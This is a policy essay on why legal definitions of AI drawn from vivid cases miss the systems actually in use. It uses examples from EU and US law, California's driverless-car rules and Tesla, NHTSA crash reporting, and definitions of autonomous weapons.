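# Why AI laws written around vivid examples miss the systems in use

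## What a legal definition does and how it can miss

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually contain a definition that sets their scope, meaning which systems, companies or acts they cover. That scope often fits badly with the systems that do harm. In 2020, after the pandemic forced the cancellation of school exams, UK regulators introduced an algorithm that derived pupils' grades from teacher assessments and historical data. Senior civil servants resigned in the row that followed. As O'Shaughnessy (2022) points out in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, the algorithm relied on decades-old statistical methods, so a law confined to deep learning (the many-layered neural networks behind today's chatbots) would not have covered it.

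Drafters often write a definition with a striking case in mind, such as a driverless car, a robot weapon, a romantic chatbot or one giant training run. That case is the definition's archetype, and its features tend to end up in the wording as conditions that every other system must meet before the law applies. It is unclear how many gaps this explains. Lobbyists win some exclusions, legislators choose others on purpose, and some gaps appear only when the technology changes after the law passes.

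### Coverage comes before duty

A law's definitions determine who has a duty to audit, disclose or register. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides scope into what a law regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and from when. If a lender's credit-scoring software falls outside what the law regulates, the lender doesn't have to audit it under that law, however strict the audit clause is.

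Policymakers can use up their political energy agreeing on which systems to regulate. In 2017 the New York City Council created a task force on the city's use of "automated decision systems". One city agency objected that the task force's definition was broad enough to include spreadsheet formulas. According to O'Shaughnessy, by the end of its eighteen-month term the task force aimed only to define which systems should face oversight.

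### What drafters build definitions from

Legal definitions of AI draw on a fairly small set of elements. One is the technique used to build the system. The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, in 2021, covered software developed with "one or more of the techniques and approaches" listed in an annex. Another element is autonomy. The US defence authorisation act for 2019 defines AI to include systems that perform tasks "without significant human oversight". A definition can also name a purpose or a type of product, such as facial recognition or a companion chatbot.

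Some laws refer to a type of harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, attaches duties to "catastrophic risk". It also sets a numerical threshold, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations; the EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Finally, a law must specify who has the duty. A Brazilian electoral resolution of 2026, for example, applies to whoever distributes synthetic campaign material but not to the developer of the model that produced it (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

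That study covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most capable models. Seventeen have at least one definition of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and that other firms can build into their products. Fifteen of the seventeen rely on a written description, on the kind of content a model produces, or on both. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical trigger and a power for the authorities to designate a model. So in most of these places a company has to compare its product with a description to find out whether a rule applies, and the answer depends on what the drafters had in mind. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey by Krafft and colleagues, which found that policymakers tend to favour comparisons with human thinking.

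Drafters usually join the elements of a definition with "and", so a system that meets five conditions out of six falls entirely outside the law. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives an example from a US federal bill on advanced AI. The bill forbids developers to "deploy" a system without complying, and it defines deployment as releasing the system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company that trains a very large model and uses it only in-house, to automate its own research, would arguably still owe the government its code, training data and model weights on request. But the ban that backs up this duty would not apply to the company, because one condition, release or access outside the developer's custody, is not met.

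The number of conditions is a poor guide to how narrow a definition is, though. The EU's 2021 draft had two, a technique listed in an annex and an output such as a prediction or decision, and *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) argued that together they classified almost all software as AI. The Act as adopted drops the annex and requires, among other things, that a system "infers" how to generate its outputs. That requirement now accounts for much of what the definition excludes. In guidelines of February 2025, the Commission gave linear and logistic regression, two common statistical methods, as examples of what is not AI. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) reports a concern that fixed-rule scoring and eligibility systems could be excluded too.

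"Or" has the opposite effect. The US defence act lists five descriptions of AI, and a system that fits any one of them counts.

### Rules as generalisations

Legal theorists described this kind of misfit long before anyone drafted an AI law. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) treats a rule as a generalisation that stands in for some reason behind it. The reason for a minimum driving age is that only responsible people should drive. Responsibility is hard to measure, so the law uses an age, such as sixteen, as a proxy, or measurable substitute. The proxy can fail by keeping a careful fifteen-year-old off the road or by letting a reckless forty-year-old drive.

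In Schauer's account, this is a rule because officials follow it even where it gives the wrong result. He calls such a generalisation "entrenched". An official who treated sixteen as a rule of thumb would test the fifteen-year-old and hand over a licence, but an official bound by the rule is not allowed to.

A legal definition of AI is under-inclusive when it leaves out systems that cause the harm the law targets, and over-inclusive when it covers systems that do not. A single definition can be both. Suppose a law covered machines that are able to achieve goals in the world. As Schuett observes, it would cover game-playing programs that nobody needs to regulate. It would also miss a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goal. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a comparative survey of legal definitions of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks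 in several steps with tools), likewise finds the texts it examines both too broad and too narrow.

Officials can correct an over-inclusive rule more easily than an under-inclusive one. If a restaurant's rule is "no dogs allowed", a manager who admits a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, and few would object. If he also bans bears and pigs, he claims more power than the rule gave him. There is also an old presumption that lawmakers who listed some things meant to leave out the rest. Schauer cautions that this contrast depends on a view about which mistakes by officials are worse, which not everyone may share. Still, an AI regulator can decline to pursue a harmless spreadsheet that the definition covers, but would struggle to fine a company whose product it omits. Under-inclusion is therefore likely to last until the legislature amends the text.

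Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, considers whether the restaurant owner could have written a better rule. The rule bars obedient dogs and admits screaming children. The owner could see that when he wrote it and could have banned anything that annoys customers, but perhaps he preferred a rule that staff could enforce. If someone later engineers a breed of dog with perfect manners, the rule will cover an animal he could not have had in mind, and the balance he struck between accuracy and convenience will have shifted through no fault of his. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene*, makes the related point that new social uses of technology can alter the setting policymakers imagine when they argue over a law, and upset the policy balance.

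An archetype is to blame for a gap in a definition only if the missed systems existed, or were plainly on the way, when the drafters wrote it. The methods behind the UK grading algorithm were decades old, so a definition that left them out could not be excused on the grounds that they were new. The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system is a less clear case. It mentioned predictions, recommendations and decisions, so it arguably excluded systems that generate text or images. Such systems existed in 2019, but few people used them.

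A law could state its goal directly and regulate any system that treats people unfairly. Such a rule would fit its purpose almost perfectly, but hardly anyone could tell in advance whether they were breaking it. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) thinks it virtually impossible to write a rule that is both perfectly clear and perfectly targeted, so drafters trade one against the other. How well a rule fits also depends on the goal it is measured against. A ban on vehicles in a park may serve quiet, clean air and the popularity of the official who imposed it, and it will fit some of these goals better than others.

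### A worked example

A legal definition can leave out harmful systems and cover harmless ones. Suppose employers use 100 software systems to screen job applicants, and 20 of them discriminate unlawfully. A law covers systems that "use machine learning and rank applicants". Ten systems meet both conditions, and six of those discriminate. The law therefore covers six of the 20 harmful systems (30%), and four of the ten systems it covers (40%) are harmless.

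| Wording | Systems covered | Harmful ones among them | Share of all harmful systems caught | Share of covered systems that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses machine learning and ranks applicants | 10 | 6 | 30% | 40% |
| The same, and handles over 10,000 applications a year | 5 | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| The same as the first row, and rejects people with no human involved | 4 | 2 | 10% | 50% |
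| The same as the first row, or scores applicants by any method | 30 | 14 | 70% | 53% |

Adding a condition with "and" can never raise the share of harmful systems the law catches, because it only removes systems from the list. It lowers the share of listed systems that are harmless only if it keeps a larger fraction of the harmful systems than of the harmless ones. The size condition keeps four of six harmful systems and one of four harmless ones, so it lowers the harmless share but misses two more harmful systems. The human-involvement condition keeps two of six harmful systems and two of four harmless ones, so it makes both shares worse. Adding a condition with "or" can never lower the share of harmful systems caught, but in this example it brings in twelve more harmless systems.

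Each condition added to a definition can also narrow what the law covers, even when the condition looks reasonable on its own. If a definition has five required conditions, and 80% of harmful systems meet each one independently of the others, the law covers 0.8⁵ of those systems, or about 33%. A drafter who checks the wording only against the archetype can easily overlook this loss, because the archetype meets all five conditions.

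Counting systems can be misleading, however. Suppose the six systems caught by the original wording each screen a million people, and the fourteen it misses each screen ten thousand. The law then covers about 98% of people's exposure to harmful systems, so the 30% figure greatly understates its reach. Drafters could do the same calculation for real products by testing a draft against a sample of systems in use.

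### Models and systems

In AI law, a great deal depends on whether a definition refers to models or systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around one or more models. Sun and colleagues distinguish the two by their components. The model consists of its trained parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture that uses them. The system adds an interface and whatever else the product needs, such as standing instructions to the model or a database it can consult. Safety filters can belong to either, depending on whether they contain trained parameters. Similarly, under a recital of the EU AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system.

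A law that regulates an AI model must be followed by the developer that trained it, while a law that regulates an AI system may instead apply to the company that builds the product or uses it. Of the 52 definitions that Schwab and colleagues collected, half describe a model and only four describe a system in the EU's sense. Another eight use the word "system" but list properties of a model. Only the EU separates the two in binding law.

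A rule aimed at an AI system can leave the underlying model unchanged. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, citing the way OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the model. OpenAI added disclosures and the service resumed. But Sun and colleagues remark that the personal data may have stayed embedded in the model.

The reverse happens when the harm comes from what a company adds to a model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and argued that explicit talk was a capability of that model. The court looked at what they had done themselves, which was to alter the standing instructions, weaken the safety constraints and design the app to draw users into explicit exchanges. Because the court was applying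 ordinary criminal law, it did not have to decide whether the app met a legal definition of AI. A statute that placed duties only on model developers would not have covered the makers of the app.

Agents widen this gap because much of what they can do comes from the memory, planning modules and tools that a product builder connects to the model. For example, a firm can give an agent access to a bank account without changing the model's parameters.

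## How a vivid case shapes the wording of a law

Legislators can write too narrow a definition without meaning to exclude anything. Suppose a state legislature takes up AI after a driverless car kills a pedestrian. After months of hearing about the crash, legislators picture AI as a machine that moves about with nobody at the controls, so their bill covers systems that "act autonomously in a physical environment". The bill does not apply to the software that the same state uses to flag suspicious welfare claims, because that software does not move and leaves the formal decision to an official.

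In this example, a memorable case draws attention, its visible features become people's idea of AI, and a drafter writes those features into the law as conditions. Psychologists have good evidence on how people recall examples and picture categories, but none of their experiments tested legislative drafting, so the claim that the same habits shape statutes is an inference.

### Why one case gets the attention

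People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this habit the availability heuristic in *Availability* and explored it in ten studies. In one, volunteers listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 volunteers who then judged whether the list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other volunteers, who wrote down the names they remembered, recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

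In another study, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, such as K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often as the third letter. But 105 people judged that most of them appear more often as the first, presumably because words are easier to recall by their first letter.

Ease of recall is usually a fair guide to how common something is, since people tend to remember common things better. It misleads when something other than frequency, such as fame or news coverage, makes an example memorable. Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that imagining one compelling scenario makes others harder to think of. That idea most closely describes what a drafter does, but they offered it as speculation and none of the ten studies tested it. They quoted earlier research by Kates, who observed that people managing flood plains seemed to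 treat recent floods as the upper limit on the losses worth worrying about.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) applies the availability heuristic to whole societies. In an availability cascade, a striking event gets people talking. Some listeners take the talk as evidence that the risk is serious, and others go along with it to avoid disapproval. Both reactions add to the talk, which makes the event even easier to recall. Activists, officials and companies sometimes start a cascade on purpose.

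The main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that stood beside more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. In 1978 local newspapers ran alarming stories about it, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised a campaign that reached national television. In polls, 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion for clean-up over five years. Two years later the Environmental Protection Agency analysed 6,000 samples of soil, air and water and found no evidence of environmental contamination at Love Canal.

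Kuran and Sunstein chose cases they regarded as costly mistakes, so their article can't show how often publicity distorts laws. The Love Canal story also concerns whether Congress acted, and offers little evidence about how it defined the law's terms. The agency had been drafting a broad law on waste sites before the newspaper stories appeared.

Besides ease of recall, cultural values may affect which case becomes an archetype. In *Fear of Democracy*, a critique of Sunstein's work on risk, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) stress that risk regulation also endorses contested cultural visions. On that view, a legislator who distrusts big companies and one who distrusts the police could read the same news and pick different cases to legislate about.

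### From a typical case to a list of conditions

People agree closely about which members of a category are typical. Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, asked 209 students to rate how well 50 to 60 items fitted their idea of each of ten categories, such as furniture or birds. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the top-rated item the best possible score. But in the *Natural categories* experiments, students disagreed about whether items of middling typicality belonged to a category, such as whether bookends are furniture, and often changed their own answers between sessions. A drafting committee might likewise agree quickly that a driverless car is AI but argue at length about whether a scoring formula is.

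In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) examined what members of a category have in common. They gave 400 students 90 seconds per item to list the attributes of things such as cars, sleds and elevators. The items came from six categories, with 20 in each. No category had more than one attribute that all 20 items shared. But the five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. For weapons, the numbers were nine and zero.

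When Rosch and Mervis explained the experiment, people generally insisted that each category must have many common attributes, even when they could not name one without a counterexample. The psychologists suggest that people think of the best examples, which do share many attributes, and that this creates an "illusion" that makes definition by fixed criteria seem reasonable. A drafter who defined "vehicle" from the five most typical ones might require wheels, an engine and a driver. That definition would exclude the bicycle and the boat, which the students ranked in the top half of the list.

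President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". To qualify, a model had to learn from broad data, generally use self-supervision (a way of learning from unlabelled data), contain at least tens of billions of parameters, work across many contexts and perform well at tasks that pose serious risks. The conditions about data, self-supervision and size describe how developers built the best-known language models of 2023, not the danger itself. A later model that performed just as well with eight billion parameters would have fallen outside the definition.

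Drafters can mention a typical feature without making it a condition. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model refers to self-supervision but introduces it with the words "including where", so a model that learns in some other way can still count. Schwab and colleagues found references to training on vast unlabelled data in definitions from the EU, Australia, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Brazil. How much such a reference narrows a definition depends on whether it is written as a requirement or an example. Chile's only definition mentions the variety of tasks a model performs but none of the other features they looked for.

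A narrow condition in one definition can affect much of a law. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* that a single bill may contain several dozen definitions, many of which refer to one another. If a bill defines "deployer" by reference to "AI system", a condition in the definition of "AI system" also limits who counts as a deployer.

### Definitions that compare AI with people

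The best evidence on how policymakers picture AI comes from *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020). The researchers surveyed AI researchers twice in 2019, with 98 and then 86 respondents, and analysed 40 policy documents published between 2017 and 2019. They sorted definitions into those that compared AI with human thought or behaviour and those that described it as reasoning correctly or achieving set goals.

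| What Krafft and colleagues measured | Policy documents | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions that mainly compare AI with humans | 57% | 28% |
| Definitions that contain the word "human" | 62% | 28% |

The researchers' column is based on only 18 definitions because writing one was optional in the first survey. Thirteen of the 18 (72%) did not mainly emphasize a comparison with humans. The second survey gave firmer support by asking respondents to choose among ready-made definitions, and 65% preferred one that described AI by its reasoning or goals. Fifteen of the 40 policy documents (38%) made recommendations about AI without defining it.

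Most of the documents, written by governments, campaign groups and companies such as Microsoft, were not statutes, and people who draft binding law may choose their words more carefully. Counting the word "human" is also a crude measure. The OECD's 2019 definition would count as a human comparison because it includes the phrase "human-defined objectives", yet Krafft and colleagues recommend it for covering technology already in use.

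They worry that definitions based on human abilities fit hypothetical future machines better than existing ones. But they did not check the definitions against a list of products, and some comparisons to humans are broad. A UK parliamentary committee, for instance, described AI as simulating "elements of human behaviour such as learning, reasoning and classification". Software that reads licence plates classifies images, so it would arguably count as AI under that description.

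There is more direct evidence that officials have a narrower idea of AI than researchers do. In earlier research on city technology policy, some of the same team found that government employees did not regard licence-plate readers, or software that compares police booking photos, as AI. In the 2019 survey, 80% of AI researchers agreed that plate readers were AI, and 74% agreed that the photo software was. An official with this narrower idea could leave both off a register even if the law covered them.

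Chatbots can now hold conversations and write essays, so a definition that compares AI to humans covers some of the most widely used systems, though it may still miss the plate reader.

*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) is a newer and larger survey of 100 definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Its sample includes national strategies and international agreements as well as legislation and regulations. A quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would treat a dollar-store calculator as AI, and another third have no definition. Imitation of human intelligence is only one of the elements Weitzel finds in the definitions. South Korea and Kazakhstan still define AI by its ability to imitate human cognition, while the EU and the US emphasise autonomy and the ability to generate predictions and decisions, according to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck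 AI'?* (2026).

The fault Weitzel reports most prominently is over-inclusion, which counts against the view that vivid cases make AI laws too narrow. But the definition of "AI" often sets only the outer limit of a law. The EU Act defines AI systems broadly and then attaches most of its duties to a list of high-risk uses. A law can therefore define AI broadly enough to cover calculators and still place no duty on a harmful system, if the narrower term that triggers the duty leaves that system out.

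### Three causes of a gap

A law may miss a harmful system because it was written around an archetype, or because of lobbying. Pham and colleagues compared the text of 1,804 US bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and April 2025, with model bills that outside groups had written. One model came from Workday, which sells software for managing employees, and another from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a campaign group. The AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a federal bill, closely follows the Lawyers' Committee text. Far fewer bills resembled Workday's text in 2025 than in 2024. Shared wording shows where a bill's language probably came from, but finding out whether Workday's version covered less would take a clause-by-clause comparison.

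A law can also miss systems because technology changes after it is drafted. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* describes the 2023 executive order as outdated almost as soon as it took effect. If the order did not cover models that nobody had built in October 2023, that gap did not arise because its drafters focused on a striking system and overlooked ordinary ones.

To help separate these causes, researchers can check whether the missed systems were already in wide use when the drafters wrote the definition, and whether an earlier draft covered them.

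| | An earlier draft covered them | No known draft covered them |
|---|---|---|
| **Already in wide use** | Lobbying, or a deliberate choice by legislators | The archetype is the likelier cause |
| **Not yet in wide use** | Someone narrowed the text, and later technology made the change matter | Later technology |

The EU's exclusion of logistic regression shows how the test works. Banks and public agencies had used the method for decades by 2021, and the annex to the Commission's first draft covered it by listing statistical approaches. An archetype is therefore a poor explanation for this gap, because the drafters had thought of the method and the text became narrower only after critics complained that the draft was too broad.

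The welfare software in the opening example would get a different result. The state was already using it, but no draft of the bill covered it. The software fails the condition that a system act in a physical environment, which is also a visible feature of the crash that prompted the bill. Such a match strengthens the case that an archetype shaped the wording, as does a committee report that repeatedly cites one incident.

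The test can go wrong. If a lobbyist supplies the first draft, there is no broader earlier version, so the gap looks as if an archetype caused it. Legislatures do not publish every draft, and records of how widely organisations used a system can be poor. Lobbying and the archetype can also combine. A company seeking an exemption, as in the lobbying over companion chatbot bills, can argue that legislators were only worried about a more alarming product. The drafting history will then show a deliberate exclusion, even though the lobbyist's argument relied on the archetype.

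### Disasters that led to general rules

Vivid disasters do not always produce narrow laws. In 1937 a US company, S. E. Massengill, sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no federal law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Federal officials had to rely on a labelling offence to seize the product. The company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

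Congress wrote a much broader law than the visible features of that case suggested. A law built from those features might have covered only liquid medicines, or diethylene glycol. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required the maker of any "new drug" to submit evidence of its safety before selling it. A drug counted as new if qualified experts did not generally recognise it as safe for the use on its label. That test applies to a syrup, a tablet or an injection.

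Thalidomide had a similar effect in 1962. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the US, where government reviewer Frances Kelsey had held up its approval. Congress then required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Thalidomide's problem was safety, so the effectiveness requirement went well beyond the case that had alarmed the public. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a reform bill before Congress when the scandal broke.

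One explanation is that a disaster leads to a general rule when someone already has a general text ready. This fits thalidomide and Love Canal. It fits elixir sulfanilamide less well, because Congress had been considering a drug bill since 1933 but added the requirement to show safety before sale only after the deaths.

Congress could also add duties to a category that already existed, because federal law had defined drugs largely by their intended use, such as curing or preventing disease, since 1906. Legislators writing an AI law often have to invent the category and the duties together, while the case that prompted them is still in the news. They could still copy the 1938 approach and regulate the failure that let the harm happen, which in that case was the sale of an untested product. Such a law might require a state agency to test any software before relying on it to make or support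 decisions about people. It would cover the welfare software, but also many harmless spreadsheets.

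## Vehicles and weapons: definitions that require full autonomy

The regulations under California's 2012 law on driverless cars leave out any car that needs a driver to watch the road, even if the car does all the steering and braking. Definitions of autonomous weapons similarly cover weapons that pick and attack targets by themselves, but leave out software that recommends targets for an officer to approve.

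### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its J3016 standard. The levels describe how the car and the person divide the driving.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does | "Autonomous vehicle" in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives | No |
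| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving | No |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road throughout, ready to take over | No |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | Takes over when the car signals | Yes |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions and can stop safely if something fails | Nothing, in those conditions | Yes |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing | Yes |

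Carmakers have put Level 2 systems on millions of vehicles, while Levels 3 to 5 are still in development, according to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a page from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

Level 2 differs from Level 3 in who has to watch the road. A bystander can't see that difference, because two cars at different levels could drive the same route in the same way. NHTSA found that even some companies had mistakenly reported Level 2 systems as higher-level ones, and that others had made the opposite mistake.

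### California's definition, clause by clause

*Section 228.02* of the California Code of Regulations contains the state's pre-2026 definition of an autonomous vehicle. That definition first required technology combining hardware and software, which any Level 2 car has.

The technology also had to be capable of "performing the dynamic driving task", meaning all the moment-to-moment work of driving, including watching for hazards and responding to them. A Level 2 car does much of this work. Its cameras detect other vehicles and it brakes for them, but the carmaker still relies on the driver to notice what the system misses.

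The definition also required the car to be able to do all this "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". A driver who can take her hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road is still monitoring, so her car does not meet the definition.

The definition then excluded cars whose driver-assistance systems cannot drive without a person's control or monitoring, and finally required Level 3, 4 or 5. Either clause alone would have kept Level 2 out, so deleting the driver-assistance exclusion would not have changed which cars the definition covered.

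A company selling a Level 2 system falls outside the definition, so it avoids the state's testing and safety-case requirements for autonomous cars. Under the current rules, a company must test its autonomous cars with a safety driver and then without one, completing 50,000 miles in each phase, before it can apply to deploy them commercially. It must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

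The archetype of the driverless car doesn't explain this gap very well, because the regulation's drafters considered driver assistance and explicitly excluded it. They may not have expected supervised systems to do so much of the driving.

### Tesla's "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles in a letter that its "Full Self-Driving" software was a Level 2 driver-assistance feature. Under that classification, the company needed no testing permit.

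The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith disagreed in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021). He distinguished a system's functional level, which is what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. He accepted that FSD was functionally Level 2, because it clearly needed an attentive driver. But he argued that the name showed Tesla was aiming for a higher level, and that the "beta" label showed the work was unfinished.

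His argument starts from the fact that companies test driverless cars with a person behind the wheel to catch mistakes. If needing that person made a car Level 2, the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver would apply to no car at all, and the legislature can't have meant that. Under the California DMV's own testing rules, *Autonomous Vehicles Modified Regulatory Text* (2020), having an employee, contractor or other designated person on board to monitor a test vehicle does not change its status.

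Smith therefore read "capability" as the ability to drive, even if the car can't yet do so safely, and loosely compared the car to a child who can drive. Tesla had also chosen which customers received the beta and warned them that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The law allows a manufacturer to designate outsiders as test drivers, and Smith thought Tesla had in effect done so.

This reading closes a loophole, but it makes coverage depend on what a company intends, and the main evidence of intent is what the company says. In 2016, Smith had treated Tesla's older Autopilot more leniently, partly because Tesla did not call it self-driving. A company could presumably avoid the law by building the same software and not calling it self-driving.

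The DMV did act against Tesla, but over its advertising. From May 2021, the company's website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department filed accusations in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. On 16 December 2025, the department adopted the judge's finding that the terms were misleading, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

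The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026).

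The advertising case rested on the fact that Tesla's cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, which had also kept them outside the testing rules. The remedy changed what Tesla called its software but added no duty to test it or report how it performed.

California has since rewritten the definition. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which the state approved in April 2026, defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3 to 5. This wording is close to Smith's aspirational level. The department may use any relevant information to decide whether a car qualifies, including a manufacturer's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage, so it isn't bound by the company's own label.

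The new wording may not cover FSD. The preceding sentence still describes a car that "is capable of operating" without control or monitoring, and Tesla could cite the department's own finding that its cars cannot do this. The department could answer that Tesla's reading would leave the words about design with no purpose. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists changes on heavy trucks, traffic violations and emergency zones, but none on driver assistance.

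### A federal order that covers both groups

In June 2021, NHTSA took a broader approach and ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or those at Levels 3 to 5. In a filing on the order, NHTSA reasoned that both kinds of technology "fundamentally alter the task of driving". The IIHS (2026), an insurer-funded safety institute, calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind.

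For both groups, the order requires a company to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Levels 3 to 5, the company must also report some crashes that only damaged property or left a vehicle needing a tow, so a dented door may be reported for a robotaxi but not for a Level 2 car.

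In an NHTSA analysis, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes involving systems above Level 2 between July 2021 and June 2025. For Level 2, Lambert (2026) found nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes in NHTSA's files by September 2026, in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Those were roughly 85% of the industry's reports, which suggests a total of about 4,600.

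Wiacek sorted crashes by type of collision rather than by injury, so his figures do not show how many people died. For Level 2, *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported 236 Tesla crashes in July 2026, the most in any month so far, four of them fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that an investigation had identified three more deadly crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on.

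These crash counts do not show which kind of system is safer. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so NHTSA does not adjust the counts for distance. Lambert thinks Tesla's drivers probably cover more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's, which would by itself produce more crashes.

Some carmakers also learn of more crashes than others. A manufacturer whose cars send it data can learn of a crash almost at once, while others may have to wait for a customer to complain. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives Ford as an example in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. Ford had no mechanism for finding out about crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia that met the reporting criteria.

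The count for Levels 3 to 5 includes many crashes that another driver seems to have caused. According to Wiacek, the automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the crashes with the system engaged. In 97% of the rear-end collisions, another vehicle ran into the automated one.

Readers can learn little from the files about whether a Tesla driver was paying attention. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential, including the description of what happened. Lambert found that Tesla had withheld that description in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. He and his colleagues have had to match the remaining details, such as city, month and vehicle, to local news stories.

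Even with these faults, the order shows that a regulator can cover supervised systems without calling them autonomous. It lists Level 2 separately, with a higher threshold for reporting, though it requires nothing beyond reporting.

### How governments define autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive covers weapons that, once an operator switches them on, "select and engage targets" (choose and attack them) with no further input from that person.

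The directive also describes weapons that give a person more control. The Congressional Research Service (2026) contrasts fully autonomous weapons with human-supervised ones, whose operators can monitor and halt an attack, and with semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" weapons are semi-autonomous because an operator selects the target before launch, even though the weapon then guides itself to it.

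Like the SAE levels, these categories depend on what the person does rather than how advanced the machine is, so a fairly simple weapon can count as autonomous. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area listening for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a match. Nobody has to know beforehand where the radar is. The Harpy fits the definition, so this archetype includes a weapon that already exists as well as the robots in films.

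Governments have debated an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that may cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. An expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has been drafting text. Its *Rolling text* (2025) defines such a weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator sets the parameters of its targets, or if an army uses it only to destroy objects. Nigeria's delegation praised the wording as technologically neutral in a later debate, according to United Nations transcripts.

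The group dropped "identify" from the definition's three verbs in May 2025 and restored it that December. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the group should drop it again. He treats identification as part of selection, and both as long processes that people and machines share. If the text lists them as separate conditions, a state could have a person perform a token part of one and claim that the weapon falls outside the definition.

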